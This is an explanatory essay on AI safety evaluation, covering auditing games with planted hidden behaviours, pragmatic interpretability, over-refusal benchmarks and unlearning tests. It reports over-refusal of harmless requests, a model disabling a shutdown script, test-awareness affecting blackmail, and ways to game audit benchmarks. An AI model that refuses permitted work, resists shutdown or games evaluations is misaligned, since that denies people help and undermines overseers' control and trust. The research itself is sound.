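Full audits are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. In one test, Haiku reads the tool's output and makes ten guesses without investigating further. In the other, a stronger model that knows the planted behaviour judges each output, and the tool passes if at least a tenth of its outputs are strong evidence of that behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

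Agents often underuse good tools. Agents given plain text completion never called it in two thirds of runs. They succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models.

Other tools distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent did, and half of them used those questions to explore ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and agents then pursued these false leads.

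Knowing the answer also makes evidence easier to recognise. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knows the answer can see the connection, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

A tool's standalone score is therefore a poor basis for a milestone if the purpose is to help auditors. The gap also depends on the auditor, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it may narrow as agents improve. A tool that Haiku could not use might still help a stronger agent.

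### A North Star and a proxy task

Nanda and colleagues want interpretability researchers to judge most of their work by tasks of this kind. Their team had already deprioritized SAEs, and they think they would have learned faster if they had measured progress by tasks from the start. They call their programme pragmatic interpretability.

A project begins with a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI go well, such as identifying the hidden goals of powerful future systems. Researchers can't study those systems yet, so they measure progress with a proxy task, an objective test on current models such as an auditing game. Before adopting a proxy task, they should ask whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

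A proxy task can also be a single prediction. If researchers believe that one sentence in a prompt makes a model act deceptively, they can predict that deleting the sentence will stop the deception, then delete it and check. Nanda and colleagues want such predictions to be about more than interpretability concepts. They consider it weak evidence when a latent seems to represent an idea, and better evidence when steering with a direction changes what the model does.

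They recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one of their own projects, a model solving maths problems in a computer terminal learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and found that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, always complied. They stopped there, without using any white-box method. (Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.)

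Researchers who don't yet have a proxy task can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, which the team tries to keep to two weeks. They should then look for a task that their findings help with. If they can't find one, Nanda and colleagues advise extending the period at most once before moving on. One commenter proposed an exception for researchers who can explain both why a proxy task is hard to find and why the work is still worthwhile. Someone replied that this was reasonable but "a high bar".

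Nanda and colleagues would also adjust or replace a proxy task that no longer tracks its North Star. They advise researchers to watch for this by repeatedly asking how the two could diverge and by testing their methods on data from a different distribution. They would usually rather wait when every available proxy is very poor. Their example is detecting deception in future models that reason in vectors instead of words, because nobody knows what those models will look like.

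### Over-optimising the proxy task

*Balancing rigor and utility*, a sympathetic review of the programme, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the North Star. Nanda and colleagues say much the same, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Their remedy depends on the judgement of researchers who have an interest in the result, and they set no limit on how long to optimise for one task.

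On AuditBench, for example, a developer could raise a tool's average by making it better at extracting synthetic documents, without making it any better at finding behaviours learned from transcripts. The list of 14 behaviours is also public, so an agent that had read it could submit any ten of them every time and succeed in 10/14, or 71 percent, of its audits without questioning the model. That is a higher rate than any tool in the study achieved. Agents built on newer models may have seen the list in their training data, so a fair comparison will need unpublished behaviours.

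Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, prefers to use objective tasks as a final check and is wary of focusing on them during a project. His team suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They altered its activations to suppress that recognition and measured how often it then misbehaved. According to Nanda and colleagues, the team could reasonably optimise the suppression but would have been wrong to optimise the rate of misbehaviour, because that rate was the experiment's result. In practice the two are hard to separate. Several ways of suppressing the recognition did not lead the model to blackmail anyone, and a researcher who keeps trying others until one does is selecting on the result.

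### Planted flaws and natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws arise naturally, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Some planted flaws are even easier to expose. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts planted by training models on synthetic documents, found that models often named the planted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. It recommends that builders of auditing games check whether tricks like this reveal the planted flaw.

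Planting can also make a flaw harder to find, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism*. They examined 80 models from *Pando*, each with a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to buy a car. The models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which repaired much of the damage. They ran nine interpretability tools on both versions. With the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations directly into words, the rules tended to become easier to find in the models that recovered the most general ability.

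They found the same pattern in 19 models from another suite, where the logit lens's success correlated with MMLU scores at 0.76. These models share only three planted quirks, so they aren't independent, and even if they were, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.5 to 0.9. Still, both results suggest that a tool can fail on a model organism because the training damaged the model. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the trained weights with the original ones, which keeps some of the planted behaviour and restores some of the lost ability.

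In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on natural behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviours from models' responses to real user prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

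An AI agent then read a transcript and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, SAEs or a tool that describes activations in words, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two target models, with predictors from any of three companies. An automated overnight search for better prompts and settings did not help either. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the written descriptions of activations included a statement that one caused the other only 0.6 percent of the time.

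This result does not settle whether natural flaws are harder to find, because the task changed as well. In an auditing game the agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas here it is given the behaviour and has to judge a proposed cause. Running the same prediction task on planted flaws would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of using natural flaws. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and other interventions, because an agent that can intervene could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result.

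In the comments on the pragmatic programme, one reader defended planted flaws by arguing that future systems will differ greatly from current ones. Prefilling, for example, may expose secrets today only because models do not resist it, and a researcher could train a model to resist it and see whether white-box tools then do better. One of the post's authors replied that model organisms are good for testing a specific property in this way, but he doubted that open-ended exploration of them would lead to discoveries that generalise. He would much rather study a real model when one shows a good version of the problem.

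### Room for basic research

Another commenter objected to the whole approach, arguing that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. In this commenter's view, Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Other commenters replied that most progress comes from incremental work.

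David Bau answered the post with a talk about Venetian glassmakers, published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work and reports progress in finding simpler circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each camp has identified something important and missed something.

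Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some researchers to continue with it, though they disagree among themselves about how much the field needs. They argue that curiosity-driven research attracts more people than its value justifies, so others should move to pragmatic work. But they say it is hard to tell whether ambitious interpretability is overcrowded, so their advice rests partly on an uncertain estimate of what other researchers are doing.

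A strict time limit could have stopped one project that Nanda and colleagues cite before it produced anything to test. Members of Lindsey's group began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and explored for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent the character. They could then test whether strengthening this direction makes a model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Nanda and colleagues accept that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started from a proxy task. They think looser limits suit Lindsey's team because of its research judgement and its early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

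## Harmlessness scores and over-refusal

Developers also judge a model by its outward behaviour, often with a harmlessness score, the share of harmful requests to which it gives no harmful answer. Ren and colleagues found that scores of this kind don't simply rise with capability. An easy way to raise them is to make the model refuse more requests, and a program that replies "I can't help with that" to every message scores 100 percent. A developer can report the gain from added refusals as safety, but the score doesn't count over-refusals, the harmless requests that the model also turns away.

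### Two models and two kinds of error

Suppose model A refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 99 percent and 30 percent. B ranks first on harmlessness alone. The table shows what each model does with 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 99 | +4 |
| Harmful requests answered | 5 | 1 | −4 |
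| Harmless requests refused | 495 | 2,970 | +2,475 |
| Harmless requests answered | 9,405 | 6,930 | −2,475 |

B refuses 4 more harmful requests than A, but also 2,475 more harmless ones. B is therefore the better choice only if answering a harmful request is more than about 619 times as bad as refusing a harmless one (2,475 / 4). A developer who thinks it is 100 times as bad should choose A, and one who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad should choose B.

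The break-even point also depends on who is asking. If a share π of requests is harmful, B is better when

H/R > (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.99 − 0.95) × (1 − π)/π = 6.25 × (1 − π)/π.

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, H/R has to exceed about 62,000. Among accounts with a record of attempted misuse, where perhaps half the requests are harmful, it only has to exceed 6.25.

Combining the two rates into one number still requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. The average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered is 95 percent for A and 84.5 percent for B. When 1 percent of requests are harmful, this average gives one harmful answer the same weight as 99 needless refusals. Reporting the rates side by side, as a paired metric, lets readers apply their own weights.

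The pair also helps to separate a model's caution from its skill at recognising danger. If a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold, lowering the threshold raises both refusal rates. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with equal spread, the means are 3.29 standard deviations apart for A and 2.85 for B, so A is better at telling the requests apart. With a lower threshold, A could match B's 99 percent while refusing about 17 percent of harmless requests instead of 30. Real models don't use a single danger score like this, but developers can still raise a model's harmlessness score by making it more cautious, without making it any better at recognising danger.

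### How training rewards refusal

Anthropic researchers ran into this problem in early work on chat assistants. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of human judgements. For the first, people asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The team used these choices to train preference models, a kind of reward model that predicts which reply people will judge better, and then trained the assistant to score well on them.

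Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained only on judgements of one did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense, because the more helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is usually the more harmful one.

Early in the project, many of the trained assistants gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on the provocative prompts, and a model only has to learn to recognise harmful requests to give it. The researchers thought this was easier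 than learning to be helpful.

The team's method of collecting data made the problem worse. People always picked the more harmful reply, so the model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the imbalance by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask people for the best reply in future.

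Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted less in larger preference models. When the team gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, part of the conflict comes from the models' limited ability rather than from the goals themselves.

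### Questions that only sound dangerous

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the 250 safe questions in *XSTest* to find out which cues trigger needless refusals. The questions share vocabulary with dangerous ones and cover ten types, with 25 questions each, including figures of speech ("kill time"), video games, definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions alone, so the team also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) became "kill a person".

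The researchers labelled every response by hand. The table gives refusals as percentages. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. A partial refusal is a response that both refuses and answers to some extent.

| Model | Safe: full refusal | Safe: partial | Unsafe: full refusal | Unsafe: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
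| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 12.5 |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt would rank first if only the unsafe questions counted. Compared with GPT-4, it fully refused 2 percentage points more of the unsafe questions, but also almost six times as many of the safe ones. Meta stopped recommending that system prompt after an early version of this work and other criticism. Without it, Llama 2 fully refused far fewer safe questions and still fully answered none of the unsafe ones.

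Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word such as "killing" regardless of what the sentence means. With the original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts, often after identifying the question as one about a game. Without the prompt, it explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but still refused to help a user beat a partner at checkers. The researchers suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe examples during safety training, but could not check because Meta and Mistral had not published details of their training data.

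### A larger test and a strong correlation

XSTest soon became too easy for the best models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions properly, and it introduces a much larger, automatically generated set. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five requests that should be harmless but still sound suspicious. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe, which left 80,000 prompts. The team added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. A hard subset contains about 1,000 harmless prompts that several leading models had refused.

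Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo became less cautious over time. The March 2023 version refused 57.4 percent of the hard harmless prompts, while the January 2024 version refused only 12.7 percent. But the later version also refused fewer of the harmful prompts, just 62 percent. Neither rate alone would have shown that users got fewer needless refusals but more harmful answers.

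Refusal rates on the hard subset are high by design, since it consists of prompts that models had refused. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8 percent of the hard subset and 73 percent of the full set. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model refused ordinary users.

Cui and colleagues also tested published defences against jailbreaks, whose developers mainly report the share of attacks they stop. Most of the defences increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. So did a system prompt that asked models to be both helpful and safe. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percent more harmful prompts and 55 percent more harmless ones. The trade-off was much better for Mistral Large, where the increases were about 20 and 10 percent.

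### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary", because a model can often give a useful reply that leaves out the dangerous part. OpenAI built this idea into the training of GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, start from a weakness of the earlier model o3, which had learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. It gave full specifications for a circuit to set off pyrotechnics when asked in neutral technical language, but refused outright when the same request began with more sinister-sounding words.

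Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. One grader gives each reply a safety score s between 0 and 1, with 0 for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's policy. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A reply can get a high h by doing what the user asked or, when that would be unsafe, by explaining the refusal and offering good alternatives. With made-up values for the pyrotechnics question, a full answer (h = 1, s = 0) scores 0 overall and a bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) scores 0.1. A general answer that points to safety standards (h = 0.6, s = 1) scores 0.6, so refusing everything is no longer the best strategy.

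Multiplying the scores can still favour a slightly unsafe answer. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would earn 0.7, more than the safe general answer. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, but under this formula a mild violation can raise the reward if it makes the answer useful enough. How often that happens depends on how harshly the grader scores borderline cases.

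Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The first pair differed only in the type of safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in many ways, so comparing them is less informative about the training method. In the first pair, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept safety similar on benign and malicious prompts. Safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though the researchers think the added failures were less severe.

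Average helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives credit for the same additions to a refusal that training had rewarded. A bare refusal gets 1 point, safety information gets 2, and concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal get 3. XSTest, however, counts a response that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal. GPT-5 answered the pyrotechnics question by declining to give any figures, citing the relevant standards and offering to draft a checklist for suppliers. A licensed technician might find that more useful than a bare apology but would still have to look up the figures elsewhere. A developer who turns refusals into polite redirections can therefore report much less over-refusal under one definition and no change under another.

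Human judgements are better evidence, because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model, and rated a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53 percent of the time, and the refusal-trained model's 30 percent. These results suggest that the new training improved the trade-off between safety and helpfulness and didn't just make the model more permissive. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries a more conservative version, which keeps the refusal and adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

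### Refusals added by classifiers

Users may be refused by the model itself or blocked by a classifier, a separate system that developers run to screen conversations. Adding such layers quickly reduces missed harm. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful requests that model A would answer and wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of A's, the combination lets through 0.5 percent of harmful requests and turns away 6.9 percent of harmless ones, which is better than model B on both counts. The independence assumption is optimistic, because a well-disguised request may fool both layers.

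A developer who reports over-refusal for the model alone would publish 5 percent in this example, not 6.9. The gap can be much wider when the classifier is deliberately cautious. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cyber requests. It said that its classifiers would still block some benign uses, but that they produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Numbers are scarcer, but according to a secondary report, The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, the company said blocks affected under 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not an over-refusal rate. But if 1 in 100 sessions were harmful and the true figure was 4 percent, at least three quarters of the affected sessions would have been harmless.

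A classifier's block rate can also fall because its rules permit more, without the classifier becoming any more accurate. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's safety report, thezvi writes that the model's classifiers trigger 85 percent less often than Fable's. This is partly because they now permit the analysis of source code but block searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

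Some safeguards send a request to another model instead of refusing it. Claude Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The user still gets an answer, so a refusal rate doesn't measure the loss from using a weaker model.

### The two rates in recent system cards

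A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Since at least 2025, Anthropic's cards have separately reported how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. That year, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of harmful requests, up from 97.27 percent for Opus 4. Because the harmlessness rate has so little room left to improve, differences in the refusal rate become more informative.

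Among the 2026 models, the trade-off between refusing malicious requests and over-refusing is clearest in tests of security work. On cyber-related cases in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate in the comparison, but refused malicious ones at the lowest rate. Anthropic ran these tests without the model's production safeguards. A reader who saw only one of the two rates could call Opus 5.5 either the best or the worst model in the group. In ordinary conversation, it rarely over-refused, and its harmless response rate was slightly below that of Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

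OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often models handle harmful requests safely against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. It describes Astra as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning that Astra gained on one measure without losing on the other. Astra also adds fewer excessive or judgemental caveats. If the result holds up, Astra is better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones, rather than just more or less cautious.

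The choice of prompts weakens this evidence somewhat. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, after older tests had become too easy. If two equally good models each fail on a random tenth of all prompts, and testers keep only the prompts that the older model failed, the newer one will fail on just a tenth of those and appear far better. Part of Astra's lead may come from this selection, to the extent that the models it was compared with supplied the hard cases. OpenAI says it expected earlier models to do worse on its jailbreak tests for the same reason, since attackers had designed the prompts to defeat them. As a partial remedy, half of those prompts came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training.

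OpenAI says that on its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. It does not report alongside these figures how many legitimate security questions Astra also refuses.

Scores from different companies are not comparable, because each company writes its own policy and picks its own prompts and graders. For the same reason, OpenAI warns against comparing even its own scores across system cards.

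### How the paired metric can fail

Developers can train on over-refusal tests as easily as on any other benchmark. XSTest's ten types of question are public, and a model could learn to accept anything set in a video game. It would then score higher on the safe questions but be more vulnerable to users who disguise a harmful request by adding "in a video game". Röttger and colleagues say that failing XSTest shows a weakness, but passing it does not rule one out. Llama 3 70B, for example, had a near-perfect record on XSTest but refused 37.7 percent of the hard prompts in OR-Bench. Cui and colleagues plan to keep adding prompts to OR-Bench so that developers cannot just fit the old ones.

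People also disagree about which requests are harmless. One OR-Bench prompt is a request for safe, legal ways to bring prohibited items into a secure area for an inspection. Cui and colleagues, who created the benchmark, left Claude 3 Opus off their panel of judges because it was too conservative and disagreed with the others. A panel that included it might have labelled some prompts differently. In a check against known labels, the panel labelled 16 percent of toxic prompts safe, compared with 8 percent for human experts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the candidate prompts were toxic, about 1.8 percent of the accepted prompts would be toxic.

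The share of toxic prompts mislabelled as harmless is small in the full set but could be larger in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts. If a mislabelled prompt were ten times as likely as a harmless one to enter the hard subset, mislabelled prompts would make up about 16 percent of it. A model that correctly refused them would look oversensitive.

The panel also restored rejected prompts to the set if a small model without safety training answered them safely. But a small model may give a safe answer because it lacks the dangerous information, which a stronger model might have. OpenAI's labels have the opposite bias. Yuan and colleagues say their classifier of user intent leans conservative and labels some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. They give "exploit this buffer overflow" (a common software flaw) as an example of a request whose intent is open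 to interpretation.

A third weakness is that an average gives every failure the same weight. Two models that each answer 50 of 1,000 harmful requests get the same harmlessness score, even if one model's failures all concern shoplifting and five of the other's concern nerve agents. In a milder case, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons in long conversations but got worse on surveillance and influence operations, and a single average could hide both changes.

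Yuan and colleagues addressed this by also grading the severity of unsafe answers. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. Because these percentages cover only unsafe answers, comparing the models also requires knowing how often each gave one.

Detecting rare failures also takes many tests. If a model refuses all 600 of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate for such prompts is still about one in 200, and an attacker can try more than 200 times. OpenAI accounts for this in its test of persistent attackers by counting a success only if Astra withstands every attempt within a fixed limit. A model with an independent 99 percent chance of withstanding each attempt has only a 37 percent chance of withstanding 100 attempts.

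### When over-refusal is worth its cost

Röttger and colleagues consider over-refusal the less serious of the two errors. It makes a model less useful but does not obviously cause harm, so they think developers can reasonably tolerate some of it in exchange for a significantly safer model. For example, refusing to describe a massacre for a television script may be worthwhile if it also stops people from using fiction to extract real instructions.

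The argument is strongest for catastrophic harm. If one biology request in a million is seriously dangerous and each needless refusal wastes one minute, model B turns away about 6.25 million more harmless requests than model A for each additional dangerous one it stops, which wastes about 12 years of one person's time. Losing that much time to prevent a petty theft would be absurd, but it would be well worth it if the dangerous answer had even a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that killed thousands of people.

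Both figures in this calculation are open to challenge. A refusal may do far more harm than wasting a minute if it holds up vaccine research or stops a security team from fixing a flaw. It may also prevent less harm than it seems, because the attacker can rephrase the request, use another model or find the information in a textbook. OpenAI's newer policy accounts for the last possibility by making the decision depend on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to causing harm, not just on whether its subject is dangerous.

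Developers can also vary the level of caution by user. OpenAI trained Astra to use a stricter refusal boundary for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A larger share of these users' requests is likely to be harmful, so the break-even ratio is lower for them. Anthropic offers verification programmes through which security professionals and biology researchers can apply for broader access. These programmes do not help a student or hobbyist who has a legitimate question but no institution to vouch for them, and an over-refusal rate averaged over all users would not show how much of the burden falls on such people.

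## Unlearning scores and knowledge that remains

A model that refuses a request still has the knowledge to answer it, so a user who disguises the request well enough may get the answer. Unlearning alters a trained model to remove specific knowledge. It first gained attention as a way to protect privacy, and researchers later applied it to hazardous knowledge so that even a successful jailbreak could not extract it.

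The usual milestone for unlearning is that a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects falls to the level of guessing, which is 25 percent with four options, and its accuracy on general questions stays about the same. The second requirement exposes methods that ruin the whole model. But both requirements measure the model's answers, while unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from the weights, or to prevent a determined user from restoring it.

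### WMDP and RMU

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a common test of unlearning on which more capable models look less safe. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents its 3,668 questions, written by academics and technical consultants. According to *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

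Publishing questions about actual weapons would have helped people build them. The team therefore asked about precursors, neighbouring topics and components, and kept 122 especially sensitive biology questions private. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This suggests the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge, at least when that knowledge is tested by multiple choice.

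Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It trains the model on hazardous and ordinary text together and minimises

E[‖h − c·u‖²] on hazardous text + α × E[‖h − h₀‖²] on ordinary text,

where h is the altered model's activation vector at one layer and h₀ is the original model's. The first term pushes activations towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by a constant c, which makes them hard for later layers to process. The second keeps activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values, and α sets its weight. Neither term measures whether a fact is still in the weights.

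The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because it was unsure the benefit would justify the harm to general ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

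RMU did far better on these two measures than the three older methods tested on Zephyr. One of them, SSD, left biology accuracy at 50.2 percent and lowered MMLU accuracy to 40.7 percent.

### Why a model at chance may still know the answers

A student who knows every answer on a four-option multiple-choice test can still score 25 percent by answering at random. A model's score on such a test likewise depends only on which of the four letters it ranks highest, and many changes to the model can scramble that ranking without erasing any knowledge.

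*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Zephyr's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, closer to chance than with RMU, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90 to 58.05 percent. All the original knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone who has them can recover it by running the model without the redirection.

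In an unaltered model, a score near 25 percent is fairly good evidence of ignorance, because knowledge is the main thing that raises it. Once researchers choose methods by how much they lower the score, it can fall for reasons other than lost knowledge. This is causal Goodhart, because lowering the score does not reduce the knowledge that used to produce it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. A model that had lost the facts but kept such test-taking habits could therefore score well above the 25 percent expected by chance. RMU's 31.2 percent may partly reflect a general disruption in how the model handles these questions.

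Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also had some evidence that RMU did more than hide answers. Linear probes on the altered models' activations did only slightly better than chance, and an automated attack failed to extract the answers to two sample questions. But probes can miss information that is in the weights but not the activations, and other researchers have since jailbroken RMU models by hand.

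### Testing whether facts are hidden or gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter definition of success. Suppose the fact to unlearn is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from randomness in training, had the true answer been the other year. If Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning process, the condition is

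I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another.

Nobody can calculate how much knowledge remains in billions of weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a recovery test. They collected facts that are very hard to guess from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then gave a simulated attacker four fifths of the facts to use in trying to recover the rest, and measured the model's accuracy on that remaining fifth. Because the attacker's facts should not help the model guess the others, any that returned were probably still in the weights.

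The test's recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the withheld facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same treatment. For knowledge from pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, the rate was at least 88 percent for all three methods tested, including RMU. These results are for versions that kept general accuracy within 5 percent of the original model's.

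Correct guesses also count towards this rate, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge survived. If the original model scored 60 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 52.8 percent. The recovered model's lead over guessing would then be 79 percent of the original model's lead.

Two checks support the test. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy on the withheld ones, so the procedure does little to teach new facts. Deeb and Roger also confined unlearning to layers that had not learned the birthdays, so they knew the model still stored them. The model's accuracy fell to 35 percent after unlearning and returned to 83 percent in the recovery test.

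A failed recovery would be weaker evidence, because a method could pass by hiding each fact in a different part of the model. The test also covers only separate facts, not skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces.

The results were different when Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays in a short extra round of training. Two of the three methods then had recovery rates below 35 percent. TOFU, another popular unlearning benchmark, also teaches a model invented facts, about fictional authors, before testing whether it can forget them. Methods may therefore look more robust on TOFU than they would on knowledge from pretraining, although Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind.

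### Benchmarks that reward recognising the question

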